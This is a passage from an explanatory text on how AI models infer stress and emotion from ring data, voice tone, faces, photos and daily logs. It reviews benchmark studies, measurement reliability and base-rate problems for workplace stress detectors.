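One participant felt bad about a few unproductive days, and their ring had recorded more activity and less recovery. The chatbot attributed the low mood to the body's "signs of stress", but the participant replied that the energy had gone into travelling with a partner. The ring had measured the activity correctly, but the chatbot and the participant interpreted it differently.

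In other cases the record was wrong, as when the ring logged runs as swimming. The chatbot sometimes told one participant that they had slept badly when they had slept well and received a high sleep score. In the final questionnaire, 48.1% of ring wearers reported problems with the sensor or tracking. These participants could at least correct the chatbot, because it told them its conclusions.

On a stress scale from 0 to 40, the average fell from 23.9 to 20.5 (14.2%) among ring wearers and from 22.4 to 21.6 (3.6%) in the other group, but the difference between the groups was not statistically significant. The ring wearers had also started higher, so some of their decline may have been a return to their usual level, and the researchers had not assigned people to the groups at random. A larger share of ring wearers felt that the chatbot understood their situation (62.1%, compared with 39.3%),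 but that difference wasn't significant either, and the two groups rated its recommendations about the same.

The study did not measure whether the ring's data revealed stress. It also had no group whose chatbot favored the ring's data over the person's account, so it can't show how much the rule about conflicting accounts contributed. Shimgekar and colleagues nevertheless recommend taking the approach further by having a chatbot present a measurement as a question and store the person's answer with the data. After a short night, the chatbot would ask Marta what had kept her up, and she could mention the concert.

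## Voice, images and combinations of sources

In the ring study, a program turned body measurements into sentences before passing them to the model. Programs often convert voice notes and photos to text in a similar way. In Marta's Friday voice note, the only sign of agitation was her rapid speech, which this conversion would remove.

### What a transcript leaves out

A speaker's voice rises and falls in pitch, varies in loudness, and may sound breathy or hoarse. Speakers also vary their pace, pause for different lengths of time, laugh, sigh and whisper. Researchers call these features paralinguistic. A recording also picks up background sounds, such as traffic, a television or other people.

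Suppose Marta's sister asks her whether she minds spending the holiday alone, and Marta answers "It's fine." The transcript is the same whether she answers quickly and lightly or slowly after two seconds of silence. Speech recognition software can preserve some of this difference by attaching a time to every word, which lets a program measure pauses and pace. The transcript still lacks pitch, loudness and voice quality.

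Even a full recording of someone's tone is only indirect evidence of how they feel, since they may pause because they are reluctant or because they are checking a timetable. El-Tawil and colleagues studied unacted speech, and even people who listened to the recordings could not judge how excited the speakers felt.

Newer models can process sound directly. Most have an encoder that turns the sound into lists of numbers, a projector that converts these into a form the language model can use, and the language model, which writes the answer. Developers often start with a language model trained on text and adapt it to speech. Much of the speech training rewards getting the words right, so a model can do well without using the speaker's tone of voice.

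### When words and tone conflict

In *Heard but Not Heeded*, Koduru, Singh and colleagues (2026) looked for where models lose the tone. They used recordings of the same sentences in seven speaking styles, including happy, sad, laughing and whispering. For each layer of four models, they trained a simple classifier to identify the style from the model's internal numbers, then tested it on a speaker it had not been trained on. In the later layers of the encoder, the classifier was right for 82% to 85% of recordings, compared with 14.3% by chance, even for Whisper, a program that only produces transcripts.

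The researchers then asked the other three models to describe the tone. Qwen2-Audio was right for 19.7% of recordings, Chroma for 22.6% and Qwen2.5-Omni for 53.7%. Chroma described "Go to hell!" as angry in all seven speaking styles, including laughing.

These figures somewhat exaggerate the loss because the classifier had labelled examples and chose from seven styles, while the models described the tone freely and the researchers sorted their descriptions into categories. This difference in method can't explain why Qwen2.5-Omni recognised 93.9% of whispers and Qwen2-Audio only 1.2%. Nor can their encoders, which are nearly identical. Koduru and colleagues attribute the gap to Qwen2.5-Omni's training, in which it also learned to produce speech. Chroma produces speech too, so this can't be the whole explanation. Even Qwen2.5-Omni recognised only 30% of the sad recordings.

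Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?*, tested models on recordings that differ in how the words relate to the tone. In some, actors say neutral sentences such as "It's eleven o'clock" with different emotions. In others, the words and tone agree, a television character is being sarcastic, or there are no words, only sounds such as laughs and sighs. The table gives the percentage of emotions that two models identified correctly, and the score for always choosing the most common emotion.

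| Words | Most common answer | Gemini 2.5 Pro, recording | Gemini 2.5 Pro, with transcript | Qwen2.5-Omni, recording | Qwen2.5-Omni, with transcript |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 16.9 | 34.9 | 41.7 | 34.0 | 19.8 |
| Same emotion as the tone | 26.5 | 37.6 | 40.2 | 36.6 | 38.6 |
| Sarcastic | 39.0 | 36.9 | 42.6 | 38.5 | 39.1 |
| None | 32.6 | 15.7 | – | 22.7 | – |

When the words were neutral, both models scored about twice as high as they would have by always giving the same answer, so they made some use of tone. Adding a transcript lowered Qwen2.5-Omni's score on neutral sentences by 14 points, even though the recording already contained the words. Reading a neutral sentence probably made the model more likely to answer "neutral".

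On sarcastic recordings, the models hardly beat the constant answer. Chen and colleagues also compare them with random guesses that have the same mix of answers as the model's own:

expected accuracy = sum over all emotions of (share of the model's answers × share of the correct answers)

For Gemini 2.5 Pro, this comes to 22.5% on sarcastic recordings without a transcript, so its 36.9% reflects something in the recordings. The models seemed to detect that speakers didn't mean what they said, but labelled anger, disgust and sadness alike as ridicule or frustration. That would still help with a message like Marta's "I love a surprise deadline", where the first thing to establish is that she doesn't mean it.

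*Robust Speech Emotion Recognition under Tone-Word Conflict* (Peng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses only test clips in which the speaker's tone contradicts the words. A language model wrote the scenes, such as an employee saying "I love it. Another spreadsheet." in a gloomy voice, and speech software produced the audio. Twelve people then removed clips in which the intended emotion wasn't clear, leaving 378. Qwen2.5-Omni identified the intended emotion in 34.7% of them, compared with 21.7% for always answering "sad".

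The same model scored 75.4% on RAVDESS, a collection of acted speech. Chen and colleagues list RAVDESS among the collections with neutral sentences, so the words can't explain that score. Either the model used the tone, or its training data included these recordings. This, together with its low score on the conflicting clips, suggests that the model can use tone to some extent but gives it too little weight when the words suggest a different emotion.

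Peng and colleagues built a system that processes sound and words separately before combining them, and it reached 59.4% on the conflicting clips. It did about 20 points worse than Qwen2.5-Omni on two other collections of acted speech without deliberate conflict, so better handling of conflict doesn't guarantee better results on speech without it.

Scripted conflicts are starker than most of what people say. Jing and Laban (2026), in *Incongruence-Aware Evaluation of Multimodal Speech Emotion Recognition in Audio Large Language Models*, measured how far words and tone differ in existing recordings. They gave both a score from −1 to 1 for valence, arousal and dominance (how much in control someone seems), and calculated the distance between them:

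distance = √[(difference in valence)² + (difference in arousal)² + (difference in dominance)²]

If Marta's words score 0.6 for valence and her voice scores −0.4, and the other two scores match, the distance between her words and voice is 1. A statistical model converts this distance into a probability that the words and voice conflict. This probability correlated at .65 with people's judgments of conflict.

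The recordings came from scripted performances, the television series *Friends* and opinion videos posted online. In all three collections, models given the audio were more likely to make errors when the speaker's words and tone conflicted more, although one of the three models did not show this consistently on the scripted recordings. Conventional classifiers trained on the same scores did no worse when words and tone conflicted, and sometimes did better, so the conflict itself can be useful evidence. But the classifiers had learned from labelled examples and the speech models had not, which Jing and Laban acknowledge may explain part of the result.

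None of these studies tested the strongest models of late 2026. Better training could probably fix much of the problem, since the encoders already capture speaking style. But it would not remove the difference between how people sound and what they feel. The correct answer in these tests is the emotion that an actor portrayed, a script called for or outside listeners perceived, which may not be what the speaker felt. Marta can control her voice for the same reasons she controls her words.

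### Faces

In *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (2019), Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues reviewed the evidence that facial movements reveal anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise. They asked how often people who feel an emotion make the expected face, and how often people who make that face feel the emotion. Adults scowled about 30% of the time when they were angry, which is more often than chance would predict, but they also scowled when concentrating or confused. Expressions varied between cultures, between situations and between people in the same situation.

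Suppose Marta is angry in 100 of 1,000 moments, and scowls in 30% of the angry moments and 5% of the others. She would scowl 30 times in anger and 45 times for other reasons. A program that treated every scowl as anger would be wrong about 60% of her scowls and would miss 70 of her 100 angry moments.

Much of the older evidence for a close link between facial expressions and emotions came from experiments where people matched posed photographs to a short list of emotion words. These experiments show that people agree on what a face is supposed to mean, but not how often angry people make the face associated with anger.

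Cowen, Sauter and colleagues replied in *Mapping the Passions* (2019) that the review had tested too simple a theory. They argued that people express dozens of emotions, often in blends, through the voice and body as well as the face. A weak link between six emotions and six textbook faces would therefore be little evidence of how informative expressions are in general. In *Sixteen facial expressions occur in similar contexts worldwide* (2021), Cowen, Keltner and colleagues used software to analyse six million videos from 144 countries. Particular expressions tended to occur in certain kinds of situation, and about 70% of this pattern was common to 12 regions of the world.

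The second study is good evidence that facial expressions vary systematically with situations, but weaker evidence about feelings, because nobody asked the people in the videos how they felt. A miserable wedding guest may smile like everyone else. The reply makes a strong case for looking at more than the face, but it gives little support to a program that infers happiness from one smile, especially in a posed photo.

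### Scenes and companions

A person's surroundings in a photo may reveal more about their life than their face does. In *Personal Visual Memory from Explicit and Implicit Evidence*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) give the example of a cat bowl and a scratching post in a kitchen, which suggest that the user has a cat even if the conversation is about something else. But a model first has to establish whether the kitchen is the user's, which a remark such as "This is my kitchen" or "I am visiting Marcus" would settle.

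If neither the image nor the conversation shows who or what is in a photo, their system, VisualMem, marks the photo as pending and extracts no facts from it. When the system later identifies a relevant person or place, it analyzes the photo again. This abstention is useful because it keeps wrong guesses about ownership out of the profile.

More photos could also show who was at the table with Marta on Saturday. If the same three faces appear at birthdays over many years, they are probably old friends. But those birthday photos would not show whether they talked to her that evening. A scene suggests how people usually feel in such a place, so it is most useful for inferring the feelings of someone who reacts in the usual way.

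### Recordings from the wearer's side

In *EgoIntrospect*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested how much a model can infer from a person's surroundings. Sixty people, with a median age of 23, wore camera glasses, a wristband, a watch and a ring during activities they had chosen themselves. The 180 hours of recordings combine video, sound, eye movements and body signals such as heart rate and sweating. The camera pointed away from the wearers, so their own faces were generally out of view.

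The wearers sent the researchers a short message whenever they noticed an emotion. The same day, they watched the recording, marked the emotional moments, and gave each one a label and a reason. They also rated each emotion's strength from 1 to 5. The test used 281 three-minute clips from 15 of the wearers, with nine possible emotions.

| Task | Chance | Best model | Human judges |
|---|---|---|---|
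| Name the emotion | 11.1% | 62.3% | 78.6% |
| Choose the emotion together with its reason | 11.1% | 66.9% | 89.3% |
| Find the strongest or weakest of four moments | 25.0% | 55.7% | 60.0% |

Google's Gemini 3 Flash, the best model at naming emotions, scored far above chance. It also beat the 34.9% it would have scored by always answering "joy", the label on 98 of the clips. Its score hardly changed when every emotion counted equally, so it did not succeed just by recognising common ones. The wearers labelled their own emotions, which makes this some of the best evidence that context can reveal them.

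The comparison with people is less certain because the human judges saw only about a tenth of the clips. Their score of 78.6% corresponds to 22 out of 28, and its 95% interval of roughly 60% to 90% includes the best model's score.

In the second task, models could have picked out the correct reason by its style, because the wearer supplied it while Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the eight wrong ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro also got the highest score on this task. In the third task, all four moments came from the same person, which is the right way to test whether a model can detect an unusually bad day. But the models also received the wearers' labels and reasons for each moment, and a reason such as "They were fighting hard, and it made me a little nervous" reveals a good deal about how strong the feeling was.

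To find out what each source added, Wang and colleagues gave two models increasingly complete inputs for the first task:

| Input | Kimi-K2.5 | Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Video | 53.4% | 30.3% |
| Video and gaze | 52.7% | 31.3% |
| Video, gaze and transcript | 56.6% | 35.6% |
| Video, gaze, transcript and body signals | 56.2% | 36.3% |

With gaze data added, Kimi got two fewer clips right and Qwen got three more. Adding the transcript then raised their totals by 11 and 12 clips, respectively. With body signals, Kimi got one fewer clip right and Qwen got two more, differences too small to show an effect in either direction. Body signals may still contain useful information, because the models may not have learned to interpret them. The comparison also doesn't show what tone of voice would add, since the models received a transcript instead of the sound.

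All the clips came from moments when the wearer had noticed an emotion. A real assistant would first have to find such moments among hours of uneventful recording. The researchers also avoided activities that consisted only of sitting at a desk, such as Marta's work on her report. Only 34 clips were labeled "stress", and many of the others came from meals, outings and visits, where the setting alone makes some emotions more likely than others.

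### Forty-two people and their daily logs

*Benchmarking Personal Intelligence Agents on Long-Horizon Real-User Daily Traces* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents JARVIS-Bench. The researchers had 42 people log meals, work, exercise, shopping and other activities for 28 to 44 days. The participants also answered 100 multiple-choice questions about their preferences. The researchers asked 54 models to predict these answers and gave no credit when a model declined to answer.

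With no information about a person, the models averaged 34.8%, compared with 25% for random guessing among four options. The full log raised this to 47.2%, and a written profile of the person added another 3.5 points. The best score from the log alone was 55.0%. With the fullest memory, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 73.2%.

That memory included a summary based on the person's survey answers, which the model was trying to predict, though the summary was vague and named no question or option. About half of the log's events were also synthetic, and the researchers had designed them to reflect the participants' preferences without stating them. When they removed these events for four models, accuracy with the log alone fell by 2 to 11 points. A company with only someone's real traces would therefore probably do worse than these figures suggest.

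The emotion task used 123 real events for which participants had provided a photo and words describing their mood. A model had to decide whether the mood was positive, negative or mixed, given the person's earlier log and either a factual description of the event or the photo. Of the events, 78 were positive, so always answering "positive" would be right for 63.4%.

| Model | From text | From photo |
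|---|---|---|
| Always "positive" | 63.4% | 63.4% |
| GPT-5 | 69.9% | 63.4% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 68.3% | 62.6% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 65.9% | 66.7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 65.0% | 65.0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 64.2% | 54.5% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 63.4% | 63.4% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 63.4% | 64.2% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 60.2% | 64.2% |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 56.9% | 62.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56.9% | 33.3% |

Five of the ten models beat the constant answer when given the text, and four did when given the photo. GPT-5 had the best text result, getting eight more events right than the constant answer, while the best photo result got four more right. With only 123 events from 15 people, these differences could easily be due to chance.

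Zhang and colleagues call this measure "partly saturated", which would mean that the models have little room left to improve. Given how well the constant answer scores, though, most of the models may have learned little beyond the fact that people usually report good moods. A score that gave equal weight to the positive, negative and mixed categories would help show which interpretation is right, because the constant answer would then score only 33%.

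The researchers recommend a harder measure, predicting the mood words themselves. They score it with F1, which combines the share of predicted words that are correct (precision) with the share of the person's words that the model finds (recall):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Qwen3.6-27B with the photo had the best result over all the events, at 41.1%. The paper doesn't report the score for always predicting the most common mood words, so it is hard to judge how good 41.1% is.

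The stronger models from the preference task, such as GPT-6 Astra, were not tested on the emotion task and might do better. The models received either text or photos, so the task doesn't show whether the two work better together. People tend to photograph things they enjoy, so the events probably include few moments that would reveal stress or loneliness.

### When another source helps

Two sources can agree because both reflect the person's state, or because something else affected both. A simple formula shows why this matters. The strength of a sign is how many times more common it is under stress than otherwise:

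odds of stress after two signs = odds before × strength of first sign × strength of second sign

Suppose Marta is stressed in one moment out of five, or odds of 1 to 4. If fast speech and a fast heartbeat are each twice as common when she is stressed as when she isn't, observing both raises the odds to 4 to 4, or a probability of 50%. But this calculation assumes that the two signs occur independently in both states. That assumption fails if, for example, she has just run for a train, which can cause both signs. If the signs always occur together, the second adds no information, and the probability stays at the 33% given by one sign alone.

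Adding a source helps if its data would differ between the competing explanations. For example, a fast heartbeat fits both stress and running, but a station announcement in the background of Marta's voice note makes running more likely, which would also explain her fast speech. The background sound may then be more useful than her words or tone.

It also helps if the sources could be misleading for different reasons. Marta's smile in the photo and her emoji in the group chat are both meant for other people to see, so she could have faked both for the same reason. A message to a friend she confides in would be better evidence than a second smiling photo. This may also be why the transcript helped in EgoIntrospect and gaze did not. Gaze marks a spot in a video the model already has, while a conversation can reveal things the video doesn't show.

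*CUE-Mem* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can use background evidence of this kind. Its 20 fictional users have long conversation histories that include images and voice messages. In half of the benchmark, the users state the relevant facts or show them in the foreground. In the other half, the evidence is in details that nobody mentions, such as pet supplies at the edge of several selfies or a cat meowing behind a voice message. The table shows how one model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, scored on four-option questions.

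| What the model received | Stated or in the foreground | In the background |
|---|---|---|
| No history | 30.0% | 25.7% |
| The whole history, with images and sounds described in text | 76.9% | 38.3% |
| Only the relevant clues, accurately described in text | 85.0% | 80.8% |

The model could draw the right conclusions once it had the background clues, but it usually didn't have them because the descriptions left them out or they were lost among other information. More detailed image descriptions raised the average score on image-based background questions from 26.9% to 46.4%. Describing background noise separately from speech raised the average score on sound-based ones from 40.1% to 51.0%.

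More detail also led to more unfounded guesses. Some questions could not be answered from the history, so the correct response was to decline. With detailed image descriptions, correct refusals in the background half fell by 16.9 points. Refusal rates in that half had been very high before, but Hu and colleagues attribute this to models overlooking the clues rather than judging well what the evidence supported.

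Giving models the original images and sounds did not solve the problem either. When Qwen3-Omni received only the relevant clues for the background questions, it scored 81.5% from text descriptions and 65.8% from the original images and sounds. People scored 87.9% from the same originals, so the clues were clear enough to notice, but they scored 54.2% when given the complete history.

The questions in CUE-Mem are about facts and habits, for which repetition is often good evidence. One meow might come from a neighbour's cat or a television, but each new recording of a meow at home makes that less likely. Ten photos of Marta smiling don't rule out loneliness in the same way, because a habit of smiling for the camera could explain all ten.

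## Why feelings and stress are hard to measure at all

More photos won't settle whether Marta is lonely, and it isn't obvious what would. No document records how she feels, so researchers have to choose what to score a model's guesses against, and the available choices measure different things.

### What could count as the right answer

Suppose a model estimates that Marta was very stressed at 3 p.m. on Tuesday. Researchers could compare this estimate with any of the following:

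| Ground truth | What it would record | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | How stressed she remembers being over recent weeks | Memory, and her mood when she answers |
| Experience sampling | How stressed she says she is at 3 p.m. | She may ignore the prompt, or describe her whole day |
| Clinician | Whether her symptoms amount to a disorder | Ordinary stress isn't a diagnosis |
| Body signals | Her heart rate or sweating | Exercise and excitement have similar effects |
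| Outside observer | How stressed she seems | She may be hiding it |
| Assigned condition | Whether she was doing a task meant to be stressful | The task may not have stressed her |

Questionnaires and experience sampling both rely on the person's own answers, yet even these agree only moderately. In *Psychometric Evaluation of Ecological Momentary Assessment Items for Mood* (Rohde, Homan and colleagues, 2026), 93 Swiss students filled in questionnaires and then rated their mood up to ten times a day for a week. Their questionnaire scores correlated with their average ratings over the first 24 hours at .40 to .48 in absolute value for stress, anxiety and negative feelings, and at .19 to .39 for depression, positive feelings and confidence in coping.

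Some of this disagreement has simple causes. The depression questionnaire covers two weeks, while the averages cover one day. Only students who scored at least 13 out of 40 on the stress questionnaire could take part, and correlations tend to be lower when participants are similar. The students also answered only 54.4% of the scheduled prompts, and they may have skipped the most stressful moments. The figures are still useful for judging models. A correlation of .48 means that two sets of answers from the same people share 23% of their variation, so it is unreasonable to expect a model that reads their emails to match a questionnaire almost perfectly.

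Body signals agree with self-reports even less consistently. *Real-Time Stress Experiences and Physiological and Psychological Responses Among LGBTQ+ Young Adults* summarises two reviews of studies in daily life. In one, 35% of 135 analyses found a significant link in the expected direction between reported stress and measures such as heart rate and blood pressure. The share was 54% for one group of measures based on small variations in the time between heartbeats. In the other, about half of 104 studies found that stress went along with a physical response. These results don't mean that stress and physical responses are unrelated, because small studies often miss real links and chance alone would produce far fewer significant results.

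*Measuring Perceived Stress in Healthy Adults in Daily Life* (Colman, Van Daele and colleagues, 2026) explains that physical and felt stress are distinct processes that develop over different timescales. A heart monitor could therefore work perfectly and still give readings that don't match how stressed the person wearing it feels.

Clinicians can ask follow-up questions, but they too depend largely on what the person tells them. They usually assess symptoms over weeks rather than a single afternoon. Outside observers often misjudge feelings, as El-Tawil and colleagues found with recorded speech.

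The choice of ground truth also affects how good a model appears to be. *FEEL* (2026), which compares datasets of body signals, reports that models score better on those with expert labels or experience sampling than on those with self-reports collected afterwards. The paper attributes this to more accurate and better-timed labels. That is plausible for experience sampling, but expert labels may just be easier to predict, because experts judge partly by visible behaviour, which may be easier to infer than feelings.

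Most studies of stress in daily life use very short self-reports. Colman and colleagues reviewed 108 smartphone studies of healthy adults and found 114 ways of measuring stress, 84 of which were a single question. Only a minority of the studies reported any evidence that their measure was valid or reliable.

### Can people be wrong about how they feel?

Suppose Marta's heart is racing and her manager thinks she looks exhausted, but she rates her stress 2 out of 7. On one view, her rating settles how stressed she is, because perceived stress is the feeling that demands exceed one's resources, and nobody is better placed than Marta to know whether she feels that. Her racing heart and tired face would then be evidence about something else, such as how her body is coping.

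On the opposing view, the rating is a description of an experience, and descriptions can be inaccurate. *Evaluation of Pressing Issues in Ecological Momentary Assessment* (Stone, Schneider and Smyth, 2022) reviews several ways this can happen. For example, someone asked how angry she was just before her phone buzzed may describe an argument from an hour ago because it seems more relevant. In a small study, the researchers phoned people during the day and asked which period they had been thinking of when they rated their feelings. After minimal training, 68% said they had focused on the moment before the call, compared with 98% after more thorough training. These percentages also rely on self-reports, so they may be too high.

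People also need something to compare their feelings with when they rate them. In a laboratory experiment that Stone and colleagues describe, some groups received more painful pressure than others, yet the groups' average pain ratings were the same because participants rated each stimulus relative to the others they received. If stress ratings work similarly, Marta might give the same average rating in a quiet month and a terrible one. It is not yet clear whether the result applies to feelings in daily life.

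Answers also depend on how a question is worded. People asked how often they were angry in the past year think of rare, intense episodes, but people asked about the past week include minor irritations. *Scales, Reflections, and Conversations* (Singh, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) adds that some people struggle to name their emotions, some give answers that make them look good, and reporting a feeling can change it.

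The psychologist Russell Hurlburt and his colleagues doubt that ordinary experience sampling captures experience as it was before people thought about it, because people may report a judgment about the experience instead. They propose a long and complex interview procedure, which would be hard to use with thousands of people.

The two views are easier to reconcile if we distinguish Marta's feeling from the number she chooses. Self-report can be the best available measure because she may know the feeling better than anyone else does, but she may still choose a number that represents it badly if she misreads the question or compares herself with an unusually stressed colleague.

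But this makes it hard to correct Marta in any particular case. Suppose a model's estimates predicted sick leave better than her own ratings did. That would be a good reason to use the model to predict sick leave, but it wouldn't prove that she had felt stressed when she said she hadn't. Stone and colleagues suggest testing self-reports by changing people's moods in an experiment and checking whether their ratings follow. This would be informative, but a mismatch could also mean that the experiment had failed to change their moods.

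### How measurement error limits a model's score

Researchers can't observe the error in a single rating, but they can estimate how much error a set of ratings contains. They express this as reliability, which *Ecological Momentary Assessment as a Measure of Intervention Change* defines as the share of the observed variation that reflects real differences in the thing being measured:

reliability = true variance ÷ total variance

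A reliability of .80 means that 80% of the variation is real and 20% is error. Errors make two measures look less closely related than they are:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of first measure × reliability of second measure)

Suppose the true correlation between a phone-based stress score and felt stress is .60, and the reliability is .70 for the score and .80 for the self-report. The observed correlation will be about .60 × √(.70 × .80), or .45.

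The formula also gives the highest correlation a model could be expected to reach. If a model predicted everyone's stress exactly, its true correlation and its own reliability would both be 1, so its observed correlation would be the square root of the self-report's reliability. That is .89 for a reliability of .80 and .71 for a reliability of .50. With a reliability of .50, a perfect model would appear to explain only half of the variation in people's answers.

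Correcting for measurement error makes some results look better. GPT-5's estimates correlated at .67 with service workers' ratings of how pleasant they felt. If those ratings had a reliability of .70, the correlation with error-free ratings would be about .80. But the correction barely changes a correlation near zero. Ding and colleagues' models reached a correlation of .05 for adolescents' sense of belonging, and even if the questionnaire's reliability had been as low as .50, the corrected figure would be only .07.

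The correction assumes that the errors in the two measures are random and unrelated. If Marta wants to seem cheerful both in her messages and on the questionnaire, the two will agree because of that wish rather than her mood, and the observed correlation may be too high. Reliability also doesn't guarantee accuracy, because someone can consistently understate her stress by two points.

Reliability also depends on whether a measure is used to compare different people or the same person at different moments. *Changes in adolescents' daily-life solitary experiences during the COVID-19 pandemic* measured positive and negative feelings with several questions each. Reliability was .91 to .97 for comparing adolescents with each other and .70 to .82 for comparing one adolescent's feelings at different moments. The study measured loneliness with a single question, so it couldn't calculate reliability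 the same way.

Feelings are especially hard to measure with a single question because a changed answer may reflect either error or a changed feeling. *Assessing and accounting for measurement in intensive longitudinal studies* recommends repeating some questions at random within the same short questionnaire. If Marta rates her stress 5 and then 3 a minute later, most of the difference is probably error.

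Changes are harder to measure than levels because the difference between two ratings contains the errors of both. Suppose stress ratings have a variance of 1 and a reliability of .80 in both January and February, and the two months' ratings correlate at .60. The difference between the months then has a variance of 1 + 1 − 2 × .60, or 0.8. Each month contributes 0.2 of error variance, for a total of 0.4. That is half of the 0.8, so the reliability of the change is only .50. *Ecological Momentary Assessment as a Measure of Intervention Change* found such a drop in reliability with real data on rumination, the habit of dwelling on negative thoughts.

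Averaging several ratings makes a measure more reliable, because random errors partly cancel out. If one answer has a reliability of .50, the average of four has a reliability of .80, as long as the underlying feeling stays the same. *Evaluation of LLMs-based Hidden States as Author Representations* (Soni, Chitale and colleagues, 2025) compared several language models on 10,090 short essays in which 120 American service workers described how they felt. The highest correlation between a model's estimates and the workers' own ratings of pleasantness was .65 for single essays and .80 for averages over two weeks.

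For arousal, the best correlation was .36 for single essays and .33 for two-week averages. Averaging should have removed random error there too, so error in single ratings was probably not the main obstacle. Even where averaging helps, a model that correctly estimates Marta's average mood over two weeks may still fail to identify her worst day.

### One set of stories, three measures of emotion

The choice of formula can change a result even if every measurement is free of error. In *Robust to Which Measure?* (Springer Nature Research Communities, 2026), Ryan Sangbaek Kim describes the results of analysing 351,734 stories about relationships from online support communities to find out whether more complex stories are also more emotional.

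Each sentence in a story gets a score for how positive or negative its language is. There are several ways to combine these scores into one figure for emotional strength:

- size of the average = |v₁ + … + vₙ| ÷ n
- average size = (|v₁| + … + |vₙ|) ÷ n
- root mean square = √[(v₁² + … + vₙ²) ÷ n]

Here v₁ to vₙ are the scores of the n sentences, and the vertical bars mean that the sign is ignored. These invented two-sentence stories show how the formulas differ:

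| Sentence scores | Size of the average | Average size | Root mean square |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and −0.9 (love, then hatred) | 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 0.3 and 0.3 (mild contentment) | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 (one outburst) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.64 |

The story of love and hatred ranks as the least emotional of the three by the size of the average, but as the most emotional by the other two formulas.

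In Kim's data, complexity correlated at −.061 with the size of the average, which would suggest that complex stories are hardly more or less emotional than simple ones. It correlated at .186 with the average size and .220 with the root mean square. Kim stresses that these links are still weak, and the strongest accounts for less than 5% of the variation. But the choice of measure changed the conclusion for the same stories from almost no relationship to a small positive one.

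Springer Nature Research Communities' *How Emotional Discrepancy Stopped Looking Like Error* describes Kim's earlier work on these stories, which concluded that emotional intensity does not grow in proportion to a story's complexity. In PsyPost's *a new study mapped 350000 relationship stories*, Kim called the near-zero correlation between the two his most surprising finding. His later comparison is a reason to check which formula produced such a result before looking for a psychological explanation.

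Software scored only the language of the stories, so these figures don't show what the writers felt. Stress ratings can also fail to show what a person felt. If Marta has one terrible hour in an otherwise calm day, her average stress is low but her peak stress is high. A model could predict one well and the other badly, so researchers have to decide which one matters before they can judge whether its prediction is right.

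### Differences between people and changes within one person

Marta may report more stress than a colleague because she is usually more stressed, or because today is a bad day. With repeated ratings from many people, researchers can separate these two kinds of variation:

share between people = variance between people ÷ (variance between people + variance within people)

In *Cooking for others is food for the soul*, participants repeatedly rated how they had felt over the past couple of hours. Differences between people accounted for 61% of the variation in positive feelings and 59% in negative ones. The rest combined real changes in each person's feelings with measurement error. This may help explain why each person's own average was so hard to beat as a prediction in the study of on-screen text.

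A behavior that goes with more stress within each person can even go with less stress across people. Suppose Marta sends 20 messages on a calm day and 30 on a stressful one, while a more sociable and generally calmer colleague sends 60 and 70. Both send more messages when stressed, but the colleague sends more overall and is less stressed. A model trained on differences between people would therefore rate Marta as calmer on her stressful days.

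In Harry and colleagues' Chameleon dataset of Reddit profiles, 26% of the variation was between users and 74% was within them, a very different split from the cooking study. The difference is less surprising given that none of the Chameleon scores came from users reporting their own feelings.

GPT-4o answered all 171 questionnaire items about personality, values, motivation and attitudes to risk on the users' behalf. It did this twice for each post, once using emotion dictionaries and similar word counts, and once using revealing phrases it picked out and interpreted. The researchers did not compare these answers with the users' own or with human raters', and they acknowledge that what people express in a post may differ from their internal state.

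A simple calculation shows how much of the 74% could be measurement error. Suppose all the scores were random numbers with a variance of 1. With three posts per user, the users' averages would still differ, with a variance of 1/3. If we mistake this for a real difference between people, its share is

(1/3) ÷ (1/3 + 1) = 25%

With random numbers, 25% of the variation would then appear to be between people and 75% within them, almost exactly the reported result. Harry and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of sampling error inflates their 26%. Correcting for it would raise the 74%, so they consider that figure conservative. But the 74% combines real changes with error, so raising it wouldn't show that people's states vary more.

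They also argue that noise would produce more varied results. With the dictionary method, the share between users was 25% to 27% for all 26 dimensions. But in a sample this large, noise would also produce very similar figures across dimensions. If the calculation didn't correct for sampling error, random scores from 1,667 users would give a share within about two percentage points of 25% for nearly every dimension.

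Both methods gave higher neuroticism scores to posts in a depression community than to posts in a general one, and higher scores for valuing security to posts about personal finance. GPT-4o's scores were therefore not pure noise, but they may have reflected the posts' topics, which don't reliably show how the writer feels. For example, someone may describe a past depression on a day when they feel well.

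Chameleon therefore can't establish how much people's states change from one post to the next. Harry and colleagues suggest experience sampling with consenting users as a next step, which would at least let users report their own states.

### What a good detector does in a large company

Even a detector with good test results can be wrong about most of the people it flags. Suppose 100 of a company's 1,000 employees are severely stressed. A detector flags 80% of them (its sensitivity) and leaves 80% of the other employees unflagged (its specificity). It therefore flags 80 employees who are severely stressed and 180 who are not.

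| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severely stressed | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Not severely stressed | 180 | 720 | 900 |
| Total | 260 | 740 | 1,000 |

The detector flags 260 people, of whom 80 are severely stressed. If Marta is one of the 260 and we know nothing else about her, the probability that she is severely stressed is 80/260, or 31%. That is about three times the 10% probability before the flag, but she is still probably not severely stressed.

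The detector classifies about 80% of the employees correctly, while a program that never flagged anyone would classify about 90% correctly. In a test where half of the participants were severely stressed, about 80% of the detector's flags would be correct. Such a test could make it look much more dependable than it would be in the company.

For half of its flags in the company to be correct, the detector would need a specificity of about 91%. Repeated monitoring would wrongly flag more people. If the detector ran once a week and its errors were independent from week to week, it would wrongly flag 59% of the other 900 employees at least once in four weeks. In practice, its errors would probably recur for the same people, such as those who always write short emails. Fewer people would then receive a false flag, but some would receive one every week.

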